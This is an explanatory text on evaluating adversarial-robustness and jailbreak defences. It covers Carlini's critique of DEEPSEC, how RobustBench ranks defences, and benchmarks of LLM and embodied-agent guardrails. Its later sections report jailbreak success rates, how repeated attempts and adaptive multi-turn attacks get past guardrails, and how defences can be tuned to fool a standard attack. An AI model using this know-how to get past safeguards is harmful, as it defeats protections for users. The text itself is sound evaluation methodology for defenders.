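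Some conferences now have committees that check the code of accepted papers and award badges. At ACSAC, a conference on applied security, code the committee had checked was more likely to run, by 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, a conference on wireless security, there was no clear difference. Olszewski and colleagues point out that ACSAC's reviewers spend a month exchanging problems and corrections with authors, while WiSec's only test what they receive. This is a plausible explanation, but submission is voluntary, and authors whose code already works may be more willing to submit it.

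Even the highest badge, which certifies that reviewers reproduced the results, does not guarantee that the code will run later. Of 22 releases with this badge, about two-thirds ran, 24 per cent did not, and the rest needed special hardware or software. In some cases, the authors had never released the data the code needed.

Reproducing a defence's published result doesn't prove that the defence works. Olszewski and colleagues note that an error in the code will also affect the results of anyone who reruns it. Athalye and colleagues, for example, reproduced thermometer encoding's published score before showing that the score was far too high.

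### DEEPSEC and its critique

A platform that reimplements many defences could save researchers from having to get old code working. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built one for MNIST and CIFAR-10, called *DEEPSEC*, and used it to compare many attacks and defences. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that the comparison was badly wrong.

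Several attacks were weaker than they should have been. These are success rates on MNIST in per cent:

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Carlini's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4 | 66 |
| JSMA | 76 | 95 |
| BIM | 75.6 | 100 |
| PGD | 82.4 | 100 |

BIM applies the single-step FGSM repeatedly. The figures of 100 come from an earlier paper, so a different model might explain part of the gap for BIM and PGD. The FGSM comparison is stronger evidence because Carlini attacked DEEPSEC's own model.

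In an early draft, Carlini described how he checked this. He copied the model's weights into a different software framework and confirmed that both versions gave the same predictions with the same confidence on every image. He then attacked the copy with FGSM from CleverHans, an established library of attacks, and succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The same altered images also fooled DEEPSEC's original model 61 per cent of the time, so the fault was in DEEPSEC's attack, not in the copying.

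Rerunning DEEPSEC's code would probably have given a result close to the published one, without revealing that its FGSM attack was faulty. In the published critique, Carlini ran the attack 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published rate of 30.4 per cent is within one standard deviation of that average. A correct version of the attack succeeded about twice as often.

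The errors also affected the ranking of defences. DEEPSEC rated a simpler form of adversarial training, called NAT, above the PGD adversarial training that Madry and colleagues had introduced, although earlier attacks had shown NAT to be less robust. Carlini found three differences between DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training and the original:

- It trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, while the original used only attacked images.
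- Its network was much smaller, although Madry and colleagues had found that robust models need large networks.
- It trained for 20 epochs on MNIST instead of 83.

An author who trusted DEEPSEC would therefore have chosen NAT as the stronger baseline and dismissed one of the few defences that had survived serious attacks. Carlini did not measure how much each difference mattered, and other parts of the test may have contributed. DEEPSEC made its altered images by attacking an undefended model and tested every defence on those same images, so it measured only how well attacks transfer. It also ranked defences by their average score over many attacks instead of their worst score.

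DEEPSEC also made the mistake of testing each defence only on images that had already fooled the undefended model, which made a weaker attack look better than a stronger one. Against PGD adversarial training, it gave success rates of 39 per cent for LLC, a single-step attack, and 16.3 per cent for ILLC, a stronger version that repeats the step. But the LLC rate was based on only 134 of 1,000 images, while the ILLC rate was based on all 1,000. LLC had therefore fooled the defence on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

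Carlini found at least one serious flaw in each of the four attacks and the one defence he examined. He did not check the other defences, so we can't tell from his critique how many of them DEEPSEC implemented correctly.

### How the DEEPSEC team replied

Carlini also posted his objections on DEEPSEC's public code page, where the team answered some of them. They admitted in the discussion of *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019) that they had "carelessly mixed" clean and attacked images, and promised to correct the code. They doubted that the mistake had weakened the defence, because a clean image falls within the range of changes used in training. Aleksander Madry, one of the inventors of the defence, replied that, in his own research, such mixtures had made models less robust.

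The team defended the other two differences. They had used the same network and training settings for every defence, and thought it would be unfair to tune each one separately. This does stop a defence from winning just because it has a larger network, but testing every defence on a small network puts any that need a large one at a disadvantage. Madry accepted that it could be fair to fix the network and training time if the other settings were tuned to suit, but said that nobody should draw broad conclusions from a setting that could cripple one of the defences. The team agreed that a further experiment with larger networks would be better.

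In another discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), the DEEPSEC team pointed out that their paper openly assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. Both points are true, but in the paper's general conclusions the team called the defences effective without repeating this assumption. Carlini reported that a conference speaker had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

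The DEEPSEC team later announced on its project page that it had reorganised the code, but the page mentions no corrected results. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to 21 May 2019 and lists 15 unresolved issues.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a comparison published later in 2019, used the original authors' code and trained models to avoid implementation errors like DEEPSEC's. Any weakness in the original training still remains, as with TRADES.

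### What to check when rerunning a baseline

Before changing the attack, an author should match the baseline's published score under the original conditions, including the test images, budget and attack, as Gowal and colleagues did. Suppose a paper reports 60 per cent robust accuracy, and a new team's copy of the defence scores 48 under the original attack and 35 under a stronger one. Of the 25 points lost, 12 were lost in reproducing the defence and 13 to the stronger attack. A team that tested its copy only under the stronger attack could not separate the two losses.

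How closely a result should match the published one depends on whether the team runs the released model or retrains it. With the released model and the same images, there is no sampling error, so any difference should come only from randomness in the attack or the defence. Running the test several times shows how large that difference can be. A retrained model will vary a little more, but Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs differed so little that a 2-point gap probably means some setting is different.

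DEEPSEC's FGSM attack shows why authors should also compare their code with an independent implementation. Matching the original number is a good test of a copied defence, but it can't detect a mistake that the copy shares with the original. Carlini recommends comparing implementations even for people who choose to write their own from scratch. If the two implementations use different frameworks, authors can transfer the weights from one to the other, as Carlini did.

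The new attack has to target the defended model itself and use the same images for every defence. Allowing larger changes to those images should never make the attack less successful. DEEPSEC failed this check on MNIST, where one attack appeared to succeed less often when the limit on changes was 0.6 than when it was 0.2.

Contacting a baseline's inventors before publishing a poor result for their defence is worthwhile, because they may have a missing file or notice a wrong setting. Even a hostile exchange can settle facts. The DEEPSEC team confirmed the error in their training loss within three weeks of Carlini's post. Most of the inventors whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke also confirmed the results. Inventors benefit from a high score, so their advice is more useful on how to run the defence than on how hard to attack it.

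Finally, authors should report the baselines that they could not run. An author who tries ten defences can expect about two to work at the rate found for AutoAdvExBench, or about four at the rate in the 2023 security study. Readers who see only those two or four may assume that the author chose them for their strength. A short note on each missing defence, giving the version tried, the time spent and where it failed, would correct that impression and might save the next team some work. If the code runs but doesn't reproduce the reported result, the table can list both results, and the author should not claim to beat the defence if that is true only against the lower one.

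### When copying a number is reasonable

Rerunning an earlier test adds very little if that test used the same model, images, budget and fixed attack as the new paper, because the score should barely change. Copying the earlier score frees computing time for attacking the new defence.

Copying a defence's published result is also reasonable when a documented attempt to run the code has failed, or when the code was never released and the paper gives too little detail to reimplement the defence. Leaving out a strong defence would usually mislead readers more than copying its result. The table should mark the number as reported and name the attack used to obtain it.

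If an earlier paper tested a baseline with a weak attack, the score copied from that paper is too high, which makes it harder for a new defence to beat. A win over that score can't be explained by the weak attack on the baseline, but the new defence's own score may also be too high, or the baseline may have been badly trained. If the new defence loses, the author needs to rerun the baseline to find out which is better.

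This does not justify copying a score that a later attack has lowered, or one from a test with a different budget or a less capable attacker. The score should also come from the paper that first reported it, because copies in later papers can be wrong, as happened with Li and colleagues' purification scores.

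## Shared benchmarks as a source of baselines

Researchers can take baseline scores from a shared benchmark, which tests many defences in the same way. These scores are easier to compare than results reported in separate papers. But the benchmark's organisers decide which defences to admit, which attacks to run and how to rank the results, and each decision affects which baseline looks strongest.

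### How RobustBench tests a defence

The public ranking described in *RobustBench* held more than 120 evaluations of image classifiers by 2021. Of these, 63 were for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. A defence joins the ranking in four steps:

1. The developers open a request on the project's code page. They need a public paper that describes the method, and a classifier that meets three restrictions on how it works.
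2. They send the maintainers the trained model, which can stay private. Developers who don't send it can join temporarily by running AutoAttack themselves, but the maintainers mark the score as unverified and may remove it later.
3. The maintainers run AutoAttack on the model. Each of the four attacks tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed.
4. Anyone may then attack the model in another way. The lowest score from any attack goes in a separate column beside the AutoAttack score.

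Every verified score on a shared benchmark comes from rerunning the evaluation. The maintainers standardise the attack but not the training, so a poor training recipe, such as the low weight decay used to train the released TRADES model, still lowers a baseline's score.

AutoAttack also warns users that its accuracy estimate may be too high if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. In 2021, only one listed model triggered the warning, the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network. When the maintainers attacked it again with 30 random starts of Square Attack instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack had reduced accuracy to almost zero, though perhaps on a slightly different version of the network, so even the column for the lowest known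 score can overestimate a defence's robustness.

The maintainers also publish many of the models, with their developers' permission, in a library called the Model Zoo, which had more than 80 models in 2021. A researcher can load one with two lines of code instead of getting an old repository running. This makes it practical to test a baseline and a new defence on the same images under a new attack. The library included 39 of the 63 CIFAR-10 models. For the other 24, a researcher would need the developers' help or their original code.

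### Which defences the ranking leaves out

The three restrictions exclude defences that standard attacks can't test reliably:

- The classifier's gradients must not be zero in general. This excludes defences that round the input to a few levels, such as thermometer encoding.
- The classifier must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because an image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
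- The classifier must not solve an optimisation problem each time it makes a prediction, because an attacker would have to calculate gradients through the whole process.

These rules exclude most of the alternatives to adversarial training. DiffPure, ADBM and randomised smoothing fail the second rule because they add random noise. The purifier LM fails the third because it adjusts each image by optimisation. Detectors are also excluded, because the ranking accepts only classifiers that score every class for every image and has no way to record a rejection.

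The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. Every model in the library was a ResNet or a Wide ResNet. Ten baselines from the top of the list would therefore be versions of much the same defence. Testing against them could show that a new form of adversarial training is better than older forms, but not how it compares with purification.

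The maintainers acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking. They considered reliable scores more important than admitting every defence, and said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test became available. This seems right because AutoAttack can overestimate a purifier's robustness enough to rank it above adversarial training, as it did in Dou and colleagues' results. Someone proposing a new purifier can still take adversarially trained baselines from the ranking, but has to rerun older purifiers under an attack designed for them.

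### Why the top entry may be the wrong baseline

*Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Carlini's website, reproduces the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking, apparently from 2024. The table compares its first two rows with three older results from Gowal and colleagues and Pang and colleagues. All scores are AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, or very close to it.

| Model | Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
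|---|---|---|---|
| First entry, 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07 |
| Second entry, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Unlabelled photographs | 65.88 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.20 |
| Plain adversarial training, 2020 | ResNet-18 | None | 48.51 |

The models in the second, third and fourth rows use the same type of network, but their scores differ by up to 13 points. Extra data probably explains most of that difference. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the two leading models used a thousand times as many synthetic ones.

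The networks also take a lot of computation to run. The numbers in a Wide ResNet's name give its depth and width, and computation grows roughly in proportion to the depth times the square of the width. A 70-16 network therefore needs about five times as much computation per image as the 34-10 network that many papers use.

Suppose a researcher develops a better way of training small models for phones, and a ResNet-18 trained this way, without extra data, scores 51 per cent. The top entry scores 20 points higher, but it uses a far larger network and far more data, so the gap is a very poor measure of the new method. The useful baseline is plain adversarial training with the same network and data. Compared with Pang and colleagues' score of 48.51 per cent for that baseline, the new method appears to gain about 2.5 points.

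A large network can also make a poor method look good. A new method that scores 69 on a WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images would beat all the older results in the table. It would probably still have made the model slightly worse, because the second entry reached 70.69 with the same type of network and amount of data.

Authors can avoid both mistakes by using the architecture and extra-data labels in the ranking. *RobustBench* also has notes on models with other aims, such as small size or fast training. For a paper on fast training, the best baseline may be a fast method far down the list. A paper needs the top entry as a baseline if it claims the best protection available regardless of model size or training time.

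Small differences in rank don't mean much. The first two entries are 0.38 points apart, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. If one model is right and the other wrong on 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. Each model's lowest known score is the same as its AutoAttack score, which may mean that other attacks failed to lower it or that nobody submitted one. New entries change the ranking, so a paper that uses it should give the date.

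### How attack settings change the order

A ranking at one budget can hide a change of order at another. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Two of the 16 were undefended. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | NES |
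|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 |
| Ensemble diversity | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

Unlike the single-step FGSM and its repeated version, BIM, NES can't see inside the model, so it estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

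Ensemble diversity matches plain adversarial training under FGSM but is 36 points behind it under BIM. Random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network, is well behind both adversarially trained models under BIM but well ahead of them under NES. Dong and colleagues think this is because its random outputs make the estimated gradients useless. An author who used only the NES column would choose a baseline that does poorly against an attacker with full access.

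The ranking of defences also depends on the attack budget. Plain adversarial training beats TRADES on clean images, where the budget is zero. Against full-access attacks, TRADES is ahead at a budget of 0.05, but plain adversarial training is ahead again at 0.15.

To show these changes, Dong and colleagues recommend plotting robustness curves instead of reporting a single score. For each image, let d be the smallest change with which an attack makes the model wrong, and set d to zero if the model is already wrong. Then

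robust accuracy at budget ε = share of images with d > ε.

One value of d for each image is enough to draw the whole curve. Some attacks search for the smallest change directly. For the others, Dong and colleagues find it by binary search, raising the budget when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds.

Researchers sometimes report the median of d, the budget at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. Under BIM, the median is 0.030 for plain adversarial training and 0.037 for TRADES. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031, falls between the two, so in the table plain adversarial training scores just under 50 per cent and TRADES scores above it.

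A crossing matters more the closer it is to the budget the models were built to resist. A crossing at 0.15 hardly affects a claim about 8/255, because 0.15 is nearly five times that budget. A crossing at 9/255 would be more worrying, because the new defence's lead would depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of budget.

A second kind of curve plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Dong and colleagues call a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after ten. This helps estimate how much effort an attacker needs, but both defences have a true robust accuracy of zero. The curve is more useful for checking the attack, which was too short if accuracy is still falling at the last step.

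Curves don't solve the problem with random self-ensemble, because each curve comes from one attack. Authors could fix this by taking the smallest d for each image across all attacks and drawing one curve from those values.

*RobustBench* criticises this comparison for omitting some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and for reporting higher robustness for a few defences than their own papers did. The comparison also used released models, so TRADES's 8.5-point lead over plain adversarial training under BIM may partly reflect when each team stopped training. Rice and colleagues found that stopping earlier could remove a gap of about that size.

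### Guardrails ranked on five measures

Benchmarks for language models have to deal with another problem, since a guardrail that refuses every request would stop every jailbreak. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) addressed this in another *SoK*, subtitled "Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models". It sorts 45 guardrails along six dimensions:

- when the guardrail acts: before, during or after the model produces its answer
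- whether it uses fixed rules, a classifier or another language model
- whether it judges single words, whole messages or whole conversations
- whether it changes the input or only inspects it
- whether it needs access to the model's internals
- whether it can explain its decisions.

An author can use these dimensions to check whether a set of baselines includes different kinds of defence.

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested nine of the guardrails, some in two versions, for a total of 13 entries. They measured security by attack success and by the share of attacks that got past the guardrail itself. They measured efficiency by added delay and memory, and utility by the share of harmless requests blocked. They scaled each measure from 0 for the worst entry to 1 for the best, then averaged the five to rank the guardrails. The table gives average attack success over nine attacks on a version of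 Llama 3, in per cent, and the overall rank.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attack success | Overall rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7 | – |
| GuardReasoner | Request | 13.5 | 13 |
| GuardReasoner | Answer | 14.1 | 11 |
| WildGuard | Request | 14.3 | 6 |
| Prompt Guard | Request | 16.3 | 1 |
| Llama Guard | Answer | 22.5 | 2 |
| Perplexity filter | Request | 23.9 | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered requests | 30.3 | 12 |

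A version of GuardReasoner has the lowest attack success of any guardrail but ranks last overall. It reasons about each request before judging it, which takes time and memory, and these two measures make up two-fifths of the overall score. A company with enough computing power might care only about attack success and false alarms. Averaging just those two scaled measures moves the answer-checking version of GuardReasoner from eleventh to first. Authors should therefore choose baselines using the separate measures that match their claim.

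The scaling also makes the ranking depend on which guardrails are in the test. Suppose the fastest guardrail adds no delay and the slowest adds one second. Two others that add 0.1 and 0.5 seconds score 0.9 and 0.5. If someone then adds a guardrail that takes ten seconds, the scores of those two become 0.99 and 0.95. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, although neither guardrail has changed.

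Averages over attacks can hide just as much. SmoothLLM has a worse average than no guardrail only because of one of the nine attacks. Without that attack, the average success rate is 23.0 per cent with SmoothLLM and 23.8 per cent with no guardrail. Another attack, which works over several turns and adapts to the replies, succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time against 12 of the 13 entries. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time against even the leading version of GuardReasoner, and 91 per cent with no guardrail. Beating that version's average would therefore not show that a new defence helps against this attack.

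### The fairness rules in CASCADE

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested single defences and combinations of them. They covered 15 defences that screen requests, rewrite requests or screen answers, and set five rules for a fair comparison:

1. All attackers have the same access. They control only the user's message, send one message per attempt and can't see inside the model.
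2. Attacks of the same type get the same number of attempts.
3. Defences that least harm the quality of ordinary answers go forward to the security tests.
4. Each attack gets as many attempts against a defence as it had against the unprotected model.
5. The final choice takes account of security, answer quality and computing costs.

The number of attempts matters because an attack counts as successful if any attempt works. Luo and Han sent harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Vicuna, an older open model. It complied with 58 per cent of them within five attempts, 83 per cent within 15, 94 per cent within 36 and 98 per cent within 80. A researcher who copied a baseline result measured with 80 attempts, then allowed only five against a new defence, could report a large gain even if the new defence did nothing.

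The third rule affects which defences can become baselines. For each stage, Luo and Han kept the four single defences that did least harm to ordinary answers. They ranked the defences because they found it hard to justify a fixed limit on lost quality. As a result, they never attacked 4 of the 15 defences, including SmoothLLM and OpenAI's moderation tool. This selection suits someone who wants to deploy a useful system, but an author can't use the results to decide whether any of the four they left out is a strong security baseline.

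The security tests used five of the 19 attacks, chosen for their success against unprotected models. Luo and Han measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and answer quality on three other models: Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The main results were these:

| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 54.0 | −0.8 |
| WildGuard, checking requests | 79.9 | −9.6 |
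| Both | 86.7 | −9.6 |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6 | −7.8 |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4 | −9.2 |

All the figures are percentages of the unprotected model's score, so a reduction of 94.6 per cent would lower an attack success rate from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

The results suggest that the baseline should sometimes be a combination of existing defences. Adding Prompt Guard to WildGuard takes very little memory and causes no measurable loss of answer quality. A new guardrail with a reduction of 83 per cent would do better than either one alone but worse than the pair. Researchers who claim that it is worth using instead of existing tools should compare it with the pair.

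Luo and Han also tested their three recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the combinations reduced attack success by 85 to 100 per cent. They included no competing combination because they knew of no comparable one, so it remains possible that another would work better on these models.

### A guardrail that blocks almost everything

For robots and other embodied agents, which carry out instructions in a physical or simulated environment, a shared benchmark appeared in 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guardrails in turn to the same simulated household agent, so that differences would come from the guardrail and not the agent. They used 300 unsafe instructions, which they altered with five attacks, and 300 safe ones. These are results for three guardrails, with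 GPT-4o planning the agent's actions:

| Guardrail | Harm carried out | Unsafe instructions stopped | Safe instructions stopped | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | – | – | 64.8 |
| RoboSafe | 5.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama Guard, text only, before planning | 20.1 | 60.0 | 2.7 | Not given |
| AgentSpec | 35.6 | 19.5 | 3.4 | 63.8 |

RoboSafe prevents the most harm but stops nearly as many safe instructions as unsafe ones. A guardrail that blocked 92 per cent of instructions at random would leave about 4 per cent of the harm and 5 per cent of the safe tasks, which is similar to RoboSafe's results. Including random blocking as a baseline would have made this obvious. If a paper compared only the harm carried out, RoboSafe would appear to be the defence to beat.

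The benchmark's overall ranking also averages five measures. RoboSafe comes last of 12 versions, and the version of Llama Guard in the table comes first. The order is the same when a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plans the actions. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the agent, although both tests used the same tasks and averaging method.

A single guardrail's results depend heavily on its settings. With Llama Guard, the agent carried out the harm in 20.1 to 34.1 per cent of cases, depending on when the guardrail acted and whether it saw the camera image as well as the text. Adding the image made both Llama Guard and a second model-based guardrail, EMBGuard, less effective at stopping attacks, but also reduced false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenes distract the guardrail from the harmful instruction. An author who added the image to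 give the baseline more information could therefore accidentally weaken it.

### Errors and tuning

An error in a shared benchmark affects everyone who uses it. In May 2022, the maintainers of RobustBench removed an unnecessary resizing step from their test on corrupted ImageNet images, and the top two entries changed places. Someone who had chosen the top entry as a baseline before the fix might have chosen the other one after it. But correcting one central list is easier than finding the same mistake in dozens of papers, as long as the organisers publish the corrected results. DEEPSEC's organisers didn't do this for its faulty attacks.

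A more serious objection is that developers can tune their defences to the benchmark's attack. They can run AutoAttack on many versions of a defence and submit the one with the highest score. That version may score well because it happens to confuse AutoAttack rather than because it is robust. The dummy-class defences show how far a score can rise without any gain in protection.

The maintainers of *RobustBench* try to limit this with the restrictions, the warning and the column for other attacks. They also plan to replace AutoAttack if a better standard test appears. But a defence that makes all four attacks fail without being robust won't trigger the warning, which depends on one of them succeeding, and the extra column depends on volunteers. An earlier project, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied entirely on outsiders to test them. The RobustBench maintainers say outsiders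 did so too rarely for the project to give a full picture of the field.

Researchers can also overfit attacks to particular models. Many have tested new attacks on the same two models, one trained with plain adversarial training and the other with TRADES. On the first model, for CIFAR-10, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points in 2021. An attack with such a small lead may suit that model better without being stronger in general, which is one reason the maintainers recommend testing attacks on many models from the library.

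For adversarially trained models, the more comparable scores from a shared benchmark are probably worth the risk that defences have been tuned to it. Stronger attacks barely lowered the scores of the top entries in an early version of RobustBench, whereas several of the published scores that Croce and Hein retested fell by more than 10 points. Copying scores from separate papers would be the better choice only if tuning inflated the benchmark's scores by a similar amount.

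The risk is greater for a defence that works in a new way, because AutoAttack may not suit it. If such a defence beats an adversarially trained model from the ranking, its score may be unsound even though the baseline's is likely to be sound. Researchers still need to design an attack against the new defence, even though they don't have to rerun the baseline.

The jailbreak benchmarks offer less protection against tuning. Luo and Han chose their attacks on unprotected models, partly because choosing attacks against particular defences could look like cherry-picking and testing every pair would take too many resources. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a specific defence. Given how often adaptive attacks succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' retest, a reduction of 97.4 per cent should count as a result against those five attacks only. A new defence that achieves a larger reduction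 still needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works.
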